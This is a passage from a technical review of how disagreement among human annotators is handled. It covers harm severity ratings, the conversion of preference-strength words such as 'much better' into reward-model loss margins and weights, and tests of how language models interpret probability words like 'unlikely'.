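Majority votes lose information in a similar way. In the main dataset that Bisharat and colleagues studied, five crowd workers graded each Instagram comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the 9,553 cyberbullying comments in the main analysis. A comment that three workers call moderate and two call severe gets the same majority label as one that all five call moderate.

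This study is about preserving disagreement, but it discards some. It leaves 1,757 comments out of the main comparisons because two or more levels tied for the most votes. It also ignores votes for "not cyberbullying" when calculating the split in severity ratings, so a comment with three votes for "mild" and two for "not cyberbullying" counts as 100% mild.

### What recalibration recovers

Bisharat and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the split among raters instead of a single verdict, and whether this required retraining. They started with a model trained on majority labels, which tended to put far too much probability on one rating, and adjusted its output in stages. They compared its predicted shares of mild, moderate and severe with the raters' actual shares using the Brier score, which is based on squared differences, so lower is better. Even a perfect model would score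 about 0.069, because a comment's five raters are a small sample of everyone who might have rated it.

| Model | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With its confidence scaled by a single number | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a fuller adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With an adjustment fitted to the raters' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
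| Retrained on the raters' splits, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

Recalibration alone therefore achieves almost as much as retraining. As the paper notes, this is good news for platforms, because the adjustment has only 12 parameters and works almost as well with one label per comment as with five.

But most of the gain came from lowering the model's confidence in the majority label. With that change alone, the model reached 58%, without any information about how raters had split. Adding that information gained nine points, and retraining gained three more. On the irony dataset and a dataset of abuse toward chatbots, the adjustment fitted to the splits did no better than scaling the confidence.

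The recalibrated model also learns how much people disagree on average, but not which comments they disagree about. When Bisharat and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to pick out contested comments, it scored 0.54, barely better than chance (0.50), and recalibration didn't help. Training on the splits also didn't help with the 487 comments that most raters considered severe.

Recalibration can't recover who disagreed, either. On the irony data, a model trained on the splits matched both men's and women's judgments better than a recalibrated majority model did. But it still matched women's judgments less well than men's, with a gap of 0.038, compared with 0.037 for the recalibrated model. A model that gives one set of probabilities for each text can't give a different answer for each group.

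### Error or information?

Researchers disagree about whether they should try to remove this variation. Some treat it as error because they see a severity scale as a shared tool, and they think raters who use it differently need better instructions. Eltaher and colleagues accept that harm is subjective but argue that a published framework reduces the problem, because readers can at least see which standard the annotators applied. A moderator also has to make a single decision about each post, even when raters disagree.

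Some variation is plainly error. Jiang and colleagues point out that people who don't know what anorexia does may see only a thin person in a picture that promotes it. They also argue that a view can be common in a country and still be wrong, since some places accept death sentences for LGBTQ people. A platform that adopted local severity ratings would also adopt the ignorance and prejudice behind some of them.

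Other researchers treat variation in ratings as information about who is harmed. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the group each post was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group, from 1 to 5. The two sides disagreed about whether a post was toxic 27.5% of the time. Some of that disagreement is chance, because each side had only three raters, but the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

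Outsiders more often saw harm where members of the targeted group saw none than missed harm that members saw, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews. The reverse was true for posts about Asians. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that the targeted group's ratings should be the standard. For most groups, this would make moderation more lenient, which people don't usually expect from listening to those who are targeted.

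Members of a targeted group don't always agree with each other. In DisaBench, raters who all had experience of disability agreed barely more than chance about whether responses were pitying (a kappa of 0.09). Kim and colleagues argue that this disagreement is real, because raters given the same instructions agreed much more about physical harm. Bisharat and colleagues argue similarly that because their raters had a rubric with examples, the remaining disagreement must come from the subject and not from vague instructions.

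Neither argument is conclusive, because a rubric can define burns clearly but pity vaguely, and one example per level leaves raters a lot to guess. Asking the same people again some weeks later would be a better test. If Ben still finds a response pitying and Ana still doesn't, they probably have different views. If their answers change at random, as severity labels nearly did when the translators repeated their work, Ben and Ana had less of a settled view to preserve.

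Both camps are right about some disagreements. Where raters lack a fact or merely use different cut-offs, as Ana and Ben may have with the paracetamol answer, a guideline can settle the matter without losing anything. But in one failure that Kim and colleagues describe, a Deaf user asks about careers and gets a list of jobs that Deaf people can do. A guideline can set whether raters call that mild or severe, but it doesn't change how much the answer hurts the user. For such cases it makes more sense to keep the individual ratings, along with who gave them and what harm they had in mind.

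## Preference labels: turning "slightly better" into training numbers

Harm ratings usually concern one item at a time, but much of the feedback that trains chatbots compares two responses to the same prompt. An annotator picks the better response and says how much better it is, usually in words such as "slightly better" or "much better". Researchers call this second judgment preference strength.

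Training software needs numbers, so developers convert each strength word, such as "slightly better", into a number. They have given nearly the same words quite different numbers, which changes what the reward model learns.

### What "much better" means on the form

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two responses. They first rated each response on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness and four other qualities. Then they chose one of seven options: either response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or neither was valid. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences.

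The guidelines define the three preference strengths mainly by the kind of fault. If one response is correct and the other isn't, the correct one is "much better". Annotators should choose "slightly better" only when the two are equally correct and follow instructions equally well.

Suppose the prompt is the question about paracetamol, and Response 1 says four grams while Response 2 says five. Under the guidelines, Response 1 is "much better". A response with the right opening hours for a shop is also "much better" than one with the wrong hours. The strength word depends on which rule a response broke, and hardly at all on what would happen to a user who trusted it. For layout and readability, the guidelines define the strength words only by other degree words, so "minor" differences count as "slightly better" and "major" ones as "much better".

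"Slightly better" also includes ties, because annotators who saw no difference had to prefer the shorter response. When Meta built its chatbot Llama 2, it gave annotators a separate label for near-ties, "negligibly better / unsure". But that label combines small differences with uncertain judgments, much as the lowest severity level did in some of the translation studies.

Suppose two annotators follow the guidelines and call the four-gram response "much better" (3), while Ana, who sees a difference of only one gram, calls it "slightly better" (1). Wang and colleagues average the three most similar labels and round the result. These three labels average 2.33, so the final label is 2, or "better", which none of the annotators chose.

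### The ordinary pairwise loss

Write Δr for the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. The usual approach, the Bradley-Terry model, turns this gap into a predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response:

σ(Δr) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δr))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log σ(Δr), which the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also writes as log(1 + e^(−Δr)). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

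Strength words don't appear in this formula, but the model can still learn something about how far apart two responses are from how consistently people choose between them. If 80% of annotators prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where the predicted probability is also 80%.

The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same number to both responses' scores leaves the gap unchanged. Wang and colleagues' best model scored the responses in one benchmark from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response at about −15 was as likely to win its comparison as to lose it. Nobody could tell from a score of −10 alone whether a response had a serious fault.

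### Two places to put the number

Developers have added preference strength, written *m*, to this loss in two ways:

Inside: −log σ(Δr − m)

Outside: −m log σ(Δr)

Meta's researchers introduced the inside version in *Llama 2* (2023). Here *m* is a margin, a number that sets how far apart the two scores should be. The outside version, from Wang and colleagues, gives the comparison more weight, as if a "much better" pair appeared in the data three times, without setting how far apart the scores should be. The table shows the loss in each case, with 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better".

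| Model's gap (Δr) | Annotators' label | Plain | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | much better | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the model ranks the responses correctly, but the inside version still produces a loss of 2.13, as large as the plain loss for a model that prefers the wrong response by 2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a high loss could lead the model to unlearn correct predictions. Training on this pair alone would only widen the better response's existing lead, so any damage would have to come through other pairs that share the same features.

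The outside version is the harsher of the two on the worst mistakes, as the last row shows.

The two versions also lead to different scores. Suppose everyone uses the same strength word for the pair on which 80% of annotators agree. With the outside version, the best gap is 1.39 whether the word is "slightly" or "much", because multiplying the whole loss by 3 doesn't change which gap minimizes it. Only the inside version treats the word as a distance, with a best gap of 2.15 for "slightly better" and 4.10 for "much better".

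### Different numbers for nearly the same words

| Developer | Slightly better | Better | Much better | Where the number goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, small margins | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Inside |
| Meta, large margins | 1 | 2 | 3 | Inside |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 2 | 3 | Both tried |
| INF | 1 | 3 | 10 | Outside |

Meta's top label was "significantly better", and it gave "negligibly better / unsure" a margin of 0.

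The last row comes from the company INF. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, started with 1, 2 and 3 and then switched to 1, 3 and 10 because the model performed better, though they don't say by how much. They made other changes too, and averaging two trained models accounts for 0.7 points or more of the final benchmark score of 95.1. The words came from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which read about 80,000 pairs and judged how much better each preferred response was.

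The numbers affect how strongly a pair pulls its two scores apart during training, measured by how fast the pair's loss falls as the gap between the scores widens. In the outside version, when the gaps are equal, "much better" pulls three times as hard as "slightly better" under NVIDIA's numbers and ten times as hard under INF's. In the inside version, the ratio depends on the current gap. A margin of 3 pulls 1.8 times as hard as a margin of 1 when the gap is 1, and about four times as hard when the gap is 3.

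These ratios describe only the pull on the scores. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out that the change to the model also depends on how differently it represents the two responses internally, which is unrelated to what the annotator wrote.

The choice of numbers can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose that in six pairs of medical answers, the only difference is whether the answer ends with advice to see a doctor. Five annotators find the answer without the advice slightly better because it is shorter. The sixth, whose question describes a possible overdose, finds the answer with the advice much better. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 3, the short answers win by 5 to 3, and the reward model learns to favor leaving the advice out. If "much better" counts as 10, the short answers lose by 5 to 10, and the model learns to favor including it. As with the weights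 for translation errors, the people who wrote the labels had no say in the weights.

### How filtering raises agreement

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. The raw labels had a kappa of only 0.489. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and threw out the 10% of pairs where even these spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, for example because two annotators found Response 1 slightly better and one found Response 2 slightly better. That left 7,118 pairs with a kappa of 0.878, which they call strong.

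These steps remove every disagreement about which response is better. If two of the remaining labels pointed in opposite directions but were at most two points apart, they would have to be −1 and 1, and the average would round to zero. The remaining labels can therefore differ only in strength, which barely affects this kappa. If annotators always agreed on the better response but chose among the three strength words at random, kappa would still be about 0.86. The published 0.878 is therefore almost no evidence that annotators agree about where "slightly better" ends and "much better" begins.

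The filtering seems to help training. When Wang and colleagues put back the widely disputed 10% of pairs, their reward model's benchmark score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used all the labels instead of the three most similar, the score fell to 92.3.

The ratings of single responses are better evidence of what the words mean. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference label at 0.90. "Slightly better" most often went with a difference of 1 point, and "much better" usually went with a difference of 3 or 4. These differences fit NVIDIA's numbers fairly well. However, each annotator had rated both responses just before comparing them, and someone who has just given a 4 and a 1 will naturally write "much better".

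### What the strength labels added

Meta trained three helpfulness reward models on its own data, with no margin, small margins and large margins. They matched the annotators' preference in 62.5%, 63.0% and 62.9% of test pairs, respectively. For "significantly better" pairs, accuracy rose from 79.1% with no margin to 80.7% with large margins. For "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, it fell slightly, from 54.5% to 54.3%.

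*Llama 2* reports that margins also pushed the scores toward two extreme clusters, more so with the large margins. Accuracy doesn't capture this shift because it depends only on which response scores higher. But the next stage of training uses the size of the scores, and Meta's researchers warn that it can be sensitive to such a shift.

The accuracy of Meta's final reward models also shows how the words relate. One model judged helpfulness and another judged safety, and each did best on its own test set.

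| Annotators' label | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The labels are in the right order in both columns, so a stronger word reliably marks a preference that is easier to predict. The spacing between labels is less stable. Converting each accuracy into the gap at which the Bradley-Terry model would predict it puts "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" in a ratio of about 1 : 1.6 : 3.2 for helpfulness and 1 : 1.8 : 4.3 for safety. Meta's 1, 2, 3 is close for helpfulness but too small at the top for safety. The converted ratios are rough, because the conversion treats all pairs with the same label as equally hard.

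As Meta's chatbot improved from week to week, annotators used "significantly better" less and "negligibly better / unsure" much more. This is encouraging, because if "significantly better" had meant the clearest quarter of the comparisons they saw that week, its share would have stayed the same.

Meta dropped the margin for its next model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. That makes sense if the margin mostly supplied information that the plain loss can learn from enough comparisons. A word like "significantly" helps show how far apart two responses are when there are few pairs, but with many pairs the model can learn this from how consistently people choose one over the other. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several loss functions and also found the plain one best overall.

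NVIDIA's dataset is small, so strength labels should matter more there. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with each loss and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a model must give the better of two responses a higher score.

| Loss | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Math and code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
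| Inside | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Outside | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The inside version gained 4.1 points on safety but lost 3.1 on math and code, and gained nothing overall. The outside version gained 1.2 points overall but also scored lower on math and code. For each loss function, the researchers saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the highest benchmark score, so differences of about a point may be partly luck.

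They then repeated the comparison starting from a model already trained to predict the helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 on its own. The plain loss lowered the score to 92.7, the inside version left it at 93.0, and only the outside version improved it, to 93.7.

The gains mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues skipped the reward model and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on the preference pairs. On one benchmark of difficult prompts, the chatbots scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the inside version and 52.9 with the outside version. The margin of error was about three points.

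Strength words might help so little because annotators have different thresholds for using them. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by comparing the strength of each preference only with others from the same annotator, so it doesn't matter if Ana says "clear" more readily than Ben. Using the labels "slight" and "clear" raised the RewardBench score by 0.6 points, well within what chance could produce (p = 0.414). The paper attributes this result to noise in annotators' reports of their own preferences and to one label being much more common than the other.

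### Training on the annotators' reasons

NVIDIA's annotators also had to write a justification for each choice, averaging about four sentences. A language model classified 61% of these justifications as discussing correctness and 24% as discussing length, so annotators used the same strength words for very different faults.

Wang and colleagues trained some models to write a justification and then name the better response, and these scored 88.1 on RewardBench. Models trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The researchers suspect that a model learns why one response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations.

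The breakdown by task is less damaging to written reasons than the overall result. The justification models scored lower on math and code (84.9 against 90.9) but higher on the hard chat tasks (82.2 against 80.0). Those tasks require a model to tell a great general answer from a good one, which is what most of the annotators' reasons were about. Wang and colleagues also warn that their dataset is small and that annotators had little guidance on what to write. The benchmark measures only whether a model picks the better response, so a justification would earn no extra credit for describing a fault's consequences accurately and helping a reader judge its severity. Training on written critiques, which usually concern a single response, needs to be evaluated separately.

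### Learning the levels from data

When nobody knows what number "slightly better" should get, one option is to learn it during training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a set of thresholds that divide the range of possible score gaps into segments, one for each label. With three strengths in each direction, there are six thresholds and seven segments, the middle one for ties. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores. If annotators say "much better" only for very large gaps, the top threshold moves up without a developer having to choose between 3 and 10.

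All annotators here share one set of cut-offs, unlike Ana and Ben in the first example. If Ana needs a larger gap than Ben before she says "much better", the learned threshold will fall somewhere between theirs.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats the labels as probabilities, so "slightly better" means that somewhat more than half of people would prefer the response. The method assumes that the labels are right on average, even if individual labels are wrong, whatever scale the annotators used. That assumption fails if most people err in the same direction, as readers of "very likely" did with climate reports, because averaging can't remove a shared error.

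Others leave out the annotators' strength words. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets each margin from the reward model's own confidence, partly because human labels are expensive.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes furthest from the usual approach. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, instead of one score. The chance that the preferred response really is better is the chance that its rating is the higher of the two:

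P = Σ_s p_preferred(s) × Σ_(t<s) p_rejected(t)

For example, suppose the preferred response is equally likely to deserve a 6 or an 8, and the rejected one a 5 or a 7. The preferred response has the higher rating in three of the four combinations, so P is 75%. The spread of the ratings can also show that the model is unsure, or that annotators disagreed.

Pairwise comparisons alone don't establish what a rating of 7 means, so the researchers added a second kind of label, in which people grade each response as bad, normal or good. Training then moves the ratings of bad responses into 1–3, normal ones into 4–6 and good ones into 7–9. On a role-play benchmark, a plain pairwise model scored 66.3 and one with margins scored 67.9. The new model scored 68.1 without the quality labels and 70.2 with them, so most of its improvement over the margin model came from those labels.

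The quality labels also made the scores easier to interpret. On RewardBench, the average mismatch between the model's confidence in a quality level and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. In a separate test, responses that experts had picked as clearly bad mostly scored between 1 and 3, whereas a pairwise score of −10 isn't tied to any level of quality. But the training also pushes ratings toward the ends of their ranges, so the difference between a 1 and a 3 may be a poor measure of how much worse one bad response is than another.

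These results depend on who supplies the quality labels. For general prompts, the researchers used rough AI labels with simple manual corrections. Adding these labels lowered a mid-sized model's RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9, though it helped on some other benchmarks. The consistent gains on role-play came from more careful labeling by people.

### Distance or noise?

When strength words improve a reward model, the gain may come from information about how much better one response is, or only from marking the comparisons that annotators got right.

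The number of annotators who prefer an answer can easily be a poor guide to how much better they think it is. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a typo to an otherwise identical one with a typo, though it is hardly better. When two answers take opposite sides on a moral question, annotators may split evenly over which is better, even if each of them finds one far better than the other.

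Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out why choices alone can't settle the matter. They divide the gap between two responses' true quality by a noise level *q* that depends on the prompt:

P(first response preferred) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / q)

Only the ratio of the gap to the noise level affects what people choose, so a gap of 2 with a noise level of 1 and a gap of 4 with a noise level of 2 both give 88%.

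Their method estimates a noise level for each prompt and combines it with margins of 1, 2 and 3. They split the training prompts into five groups and train five trial models, each on four of the groups. They then check how far each trial model's gap is above or below the margin on the prompts it hasn't seen. A small network learns to predict a noise level between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt, and the final training divides by it. The best version also divides each response's score by its length.

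They tested this on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to NVIDIA's dataset. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each chatbot's responses to those of a chatbot trained with plain DPO, on two sets of prompts. All the chatbots used the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned noise | 59.4% | 55.8% |
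| Margins and length correction | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| SimPO (length correction, no strength labels) | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margins, learned noise and length correction | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The full method is clearly the best, but margins account for only a modest part of the improvement. Margins alone helped a little, and they made almost no difference with a smaller 1-billion-parameter model (50.5% and 50.6%). SimPO, an earlier method that ignores strength words, did better than margins alone on both sets.

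The learned noise level may not come from annotators. Khorasani and colleagues say it could also reflect difficult tasks, unclear prompts or errors in the trial models. One comparison isn't enough to measure a prompt's noise level. In NVIDIA's first dataset, all but one of the 6,765 training prompts had only one pair of responses, so the network has to estimate their noise levels from similar prompts.

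In the same paper, the researchers tested whether stronger words mark more reliable choices. For each pair in the newer dataset, they hid one annotator's label and compared it with the rest. When the other annotators agreed on the better response and their average strength was low (1 to 1.5), the hidden label favored the same response 96.35% of the time. At higher average strengths, it did so in all 3,929 cases.

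A perfect score is suspicious in labels from people. If NVIDIA filtered this dataset as it did the first one, the filter would guarantee that score. It would have removed any set of labels containing both a 2 and a −1, because they are three points apart. A label that favored a different response from the other two could remain only if all three preferences were slight. The test would then show the effect of the filter and provide little evidence about annotators.

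Other evidence that strong preferences are less noisy doesn't have this problem. Meta reports that its annotators agreed more often on pairs with clearer differences. In NVIDIA's first dataset, Response 2 won 5.1 percentage points more often than Response 1, and 3.7 of those points came from "slightly better" labels. Annotators with only a slight preference are the most likely to be swayed by which response came last, though stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

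On balance, the training gains fit the noise explanation at least as well as the distance explanation. In NVIDIA's experiment, the loss that treats the words as distances gained nothing over the plain one, while the loss that only gives strong preferences more weight gained 1.2 points. Removing disputed labels gained about as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that the outside version works partly because slight preferences contain more errors. The small gains from margins in Meta's experiment don't prove that the words indicate distance, since the inside version also gives strong preferences more influence on training.

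Benchmarks like RewardBench can't settle the question, because they test only whether a reward model scores the better response higher. It would help to ask annotators separately how much better a response is and how sure they are, so that the typo could be recorded as a tiny difference that the annotator is sure of.

Checking the spacing between the numbers requires a separate test, with several responses to the same prompt. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, then A should be "better" than C on a scale of 1, 2, 3. On INF's scale of 1, 3, 10, three "slightly better" steps should add up to "better". Current data hardly allow this test. Khorasani and colleagues looked for prompts with a closed loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and A with C, and found none in NVIDIA's first dataset and one among the 22,756 prompts in the second.

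## Language models reading "unlikely" and "slightly"

Developers decide what number "slightly better" stands for in preference labels, but nobody assigns numbers to the words when a language model reads criticism in ordinary prose. The model learned what the words mean from its training text, and researchers can find out those meanings only by testing it.

Early language models had barely learned probability words such as "unlikely". In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave models a short text and two versions of a conclusion to choose between, such as "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". The wrong probability word was at least 40 percentage points away from the right one. Human annotators chose correctly 89.5% of the time. The small models GPT-2 and RoBERTa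 scored 46% and 53%, about as good as guessing.

### Nineteen models and eleven probability words

Newer models do much better. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 of them, from small open models such as Mistral-7B to large commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 11 words, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked ten times per word for the probability, from 0 to 100, that an event described by that word would happen. They compared the answers with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had pooled from 20 studies.

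On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did, and nearly all of them agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The models' answers also varied most for this word. The human average of 37 combines two meanings, one very low and one close to 50, so the models may be using the higher one.

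For the words between the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people, whether the word was positive or negative. The models therefore put "likely" further from 50 than people did, and "unlikely" closer to it. The human averages for these two words add up to 85 and the models' averages to about 96, a difference of about 11 points. The difference between the sums was about 7 points for "improbable" and "probable", and about 3 for "very unlikely" and "very likely".

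In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues report a systematic upward bias for negative words, which is more than their tests support. Positive words also shifted up, and the extra shift for negative words averaged only 2.1 points, with half the models showing 0.9 points or less. The extra shift was at the usual threshold for significance in one test (p = 0.05) and just missed it in another (p = 0.067). It was no longer significant when the models also had to give reasons. Later in the paper, the researchers call it "suggestive rather than established".

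Even the general upward shift depends on which people the models are compared with. Several of the human studies discussed earlier give averages for both "likely" and "unlikely".

| Who gave the numbers | "Likely" plus "unlikely" |
|---|---|
| People in Mosteller and Youtz's 20 studies | 85 |
| People in the review of health studies | 90 |
| The 19 language models | 96 |
| Readers of climate sentences | 98 |
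| Readers of intelligence sentences | 102 |

The models fall in the middle of the human groups. The comparison is rough because the last two groups read the words in full sentences, while the models were given the words alone. But a different benchmark could have shrunk or reversed the upward shift.

Petridis and colleagues warn that the shift could mislead people. If a model calls a side effect "unlikely" when its estimate is 25%, a patient who takes the word to mean 15% will feel safer than that estimate justifies. The warning assumes that models use a word the same way they read it, which may not be true.

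In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer exam questions and add a probability word, then gave each word the value that best predicted whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o on science questions, the value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 in human surveys. The value for "likely" was exactly 0, which would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word. I wouldn't take these values literally, because several phrases share the same value and the range runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so the values may have been rescaled.

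On grade-school math, when they used the values people give to confidence words, a right answer from GPT-4o had a 41% chance of carrying a more confident word than a wrong one, compared with 50% for random wording. So people who trusted GPT-4o's confident wording on these problems would have done slightly worse than people who ignored it. Using values fitted to the model raised the 41% to about 60%. Values fitted to one model largely carried over to others, though no single set suited every model.

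### Asking for reasons

Petridis and colleagues repeated their test, this time also asking each model to give a reason in three or four sentences. Most models gave more similar numbers across their ten answers. But the differences between models grew, and the upward shift remained. Some smaller models, such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, gave numbers even further from people's for "possible" and "probable".

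The answer form listed the number before the reason. A model that filled it in that order gave its number before writing its reason, so the experiment may not show what happens when a model reasons first.

Asking for reasons caused new mistakes in a few models. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50% because it had no context, and at least once it reversed the scale and answered 90%. GPT-OSS-20B put "almost certain" at 1% in one trial because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text. Several large models also varied more on "possible" when asked for reasons, though they hardly varied on any other word. Petridis and colleagues suspect that explaining brought out both meanings of "possible", but ten answers per model are too few to check this.

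Getting nearly the same number from one model in ten runs doesn't show that a word has a settled meaning, because another model may be just as consistent at a different number. A developer who tests only one model could easily miss this.

### From number to word and back

The same researchers also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, such as 20, and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave the word or phrase back and asked for a number. If the model gives "unlikely" for 20 and then 25 for "unlikely", the round-trip error is 5 points. They ran 150 of these round trips for each model.

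Some error is unavoidable, because no model has a different phrase for every number. If a model only ever gives *k* evenly spaced numbers, each covers a band 100/*k* points wide, and a random number in that band is on average a quarter of the band's width from the middle. The lowest possible average error is therefore 25/*k*. This is 5 points for a model with five answers, and 25 points for a model that gave 50 every time.

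| Model | Different numbers given | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma4 26B | 17 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50: the last three in the table and Qwen-14B. A model with an error of 27 may still be using the number it received, because two unrelated numbers between 0 and 100 are on average about 33 points apart. To check, the researchers shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled answers did as well as the real ones. Only Mistral-7B clearly failed this test, and Llama3-8B was borderline. The paper's discussion describes some commercial models as being at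 chance level, but GPT-5.4 nano, the only commercial model among the worst four, was clearly better than chance.

Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma4 8B was often inconsistent, giving about three different words in five tries at the same number.

A model can get a good round-trip score without using words as people do. A model that called 80% "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 80% would score perfectly. The test also has the same model choose the word and interpret it, whereas a critique usually passes from a person to a model, from a model to a person, or between two different models.

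### When the model disagrees with the speaker

So far the words have been considered in isolation. In real feedback they are attached to a claim, which the model may already be inclined to accept or reject.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether this opinion affects how a model reads someone else's words. They showed 94 Americans and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. The first set of sentences was about things nobody could check, such as whether somebody's boss has two pets. Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did, partly because individual people's answers varied widely.

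The second set used statements about well-known facts, half of them true and half false. The speaker's probability word should mean the same either way, but the six best models read it as 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller gap. On 400 more statements from school science, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements, by about 6 to 17 points.

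Some of this may be reasonable. If Sonia says it is "possible" that Lima is the capital of Peru, a listener who knows the claim is true might suspect that she is fairly sure and just being careful. But people had the same reason to suspect this, and their answers moved far less.

In June 2024, Belem and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". One finding was that humans are the main cause of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. The other was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, and ChatGPT wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The vaccine headline misreports how sure the scientists in the passage were, though most readers will prefer its caution.

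The same tendency would do more damage in feedback. Suppose Ana writes that the chatbot's answer about five grams of paracetamol is "possibly harmful", and the model processing her feedback wrongly treats that dose as safe. If it handles her criticism as the tested models handled false statements, it will interpret "possibly" as a low probability. Her warning would then have the least effect when the model is wrong about the danger, which is when the warning matters most. This is a guess, because Belem and colleagues tested trivia and science facts, not criticism. Newer models may also be less affected.

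### English and Chinese prompts

The language of the prompt mattered for older models too. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 probability phrases into 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for probabilities. They then translated everything into Chinese and asked again.

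The median answer for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between the two languages in both models. For "we doubt", it differed by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Tang and colleagues call the differences between languages "minor" in the introduction and "more significant" in the discussion, and each description fits some of the phrases.

The gap for "we doubt" may come from the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, which can also mean "suspect". "We suspect they will launch before us" means nearly the opposite of "we doubt they will launch before us". ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed from the human answer for this phrase, by 40 points. But the people in the comparison rated the English phrases, so without Chinese speakers' ratings of the Chinese ones, it is unclear whether the models misread the translation or read it correctly.

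### Ten ways of asking for more

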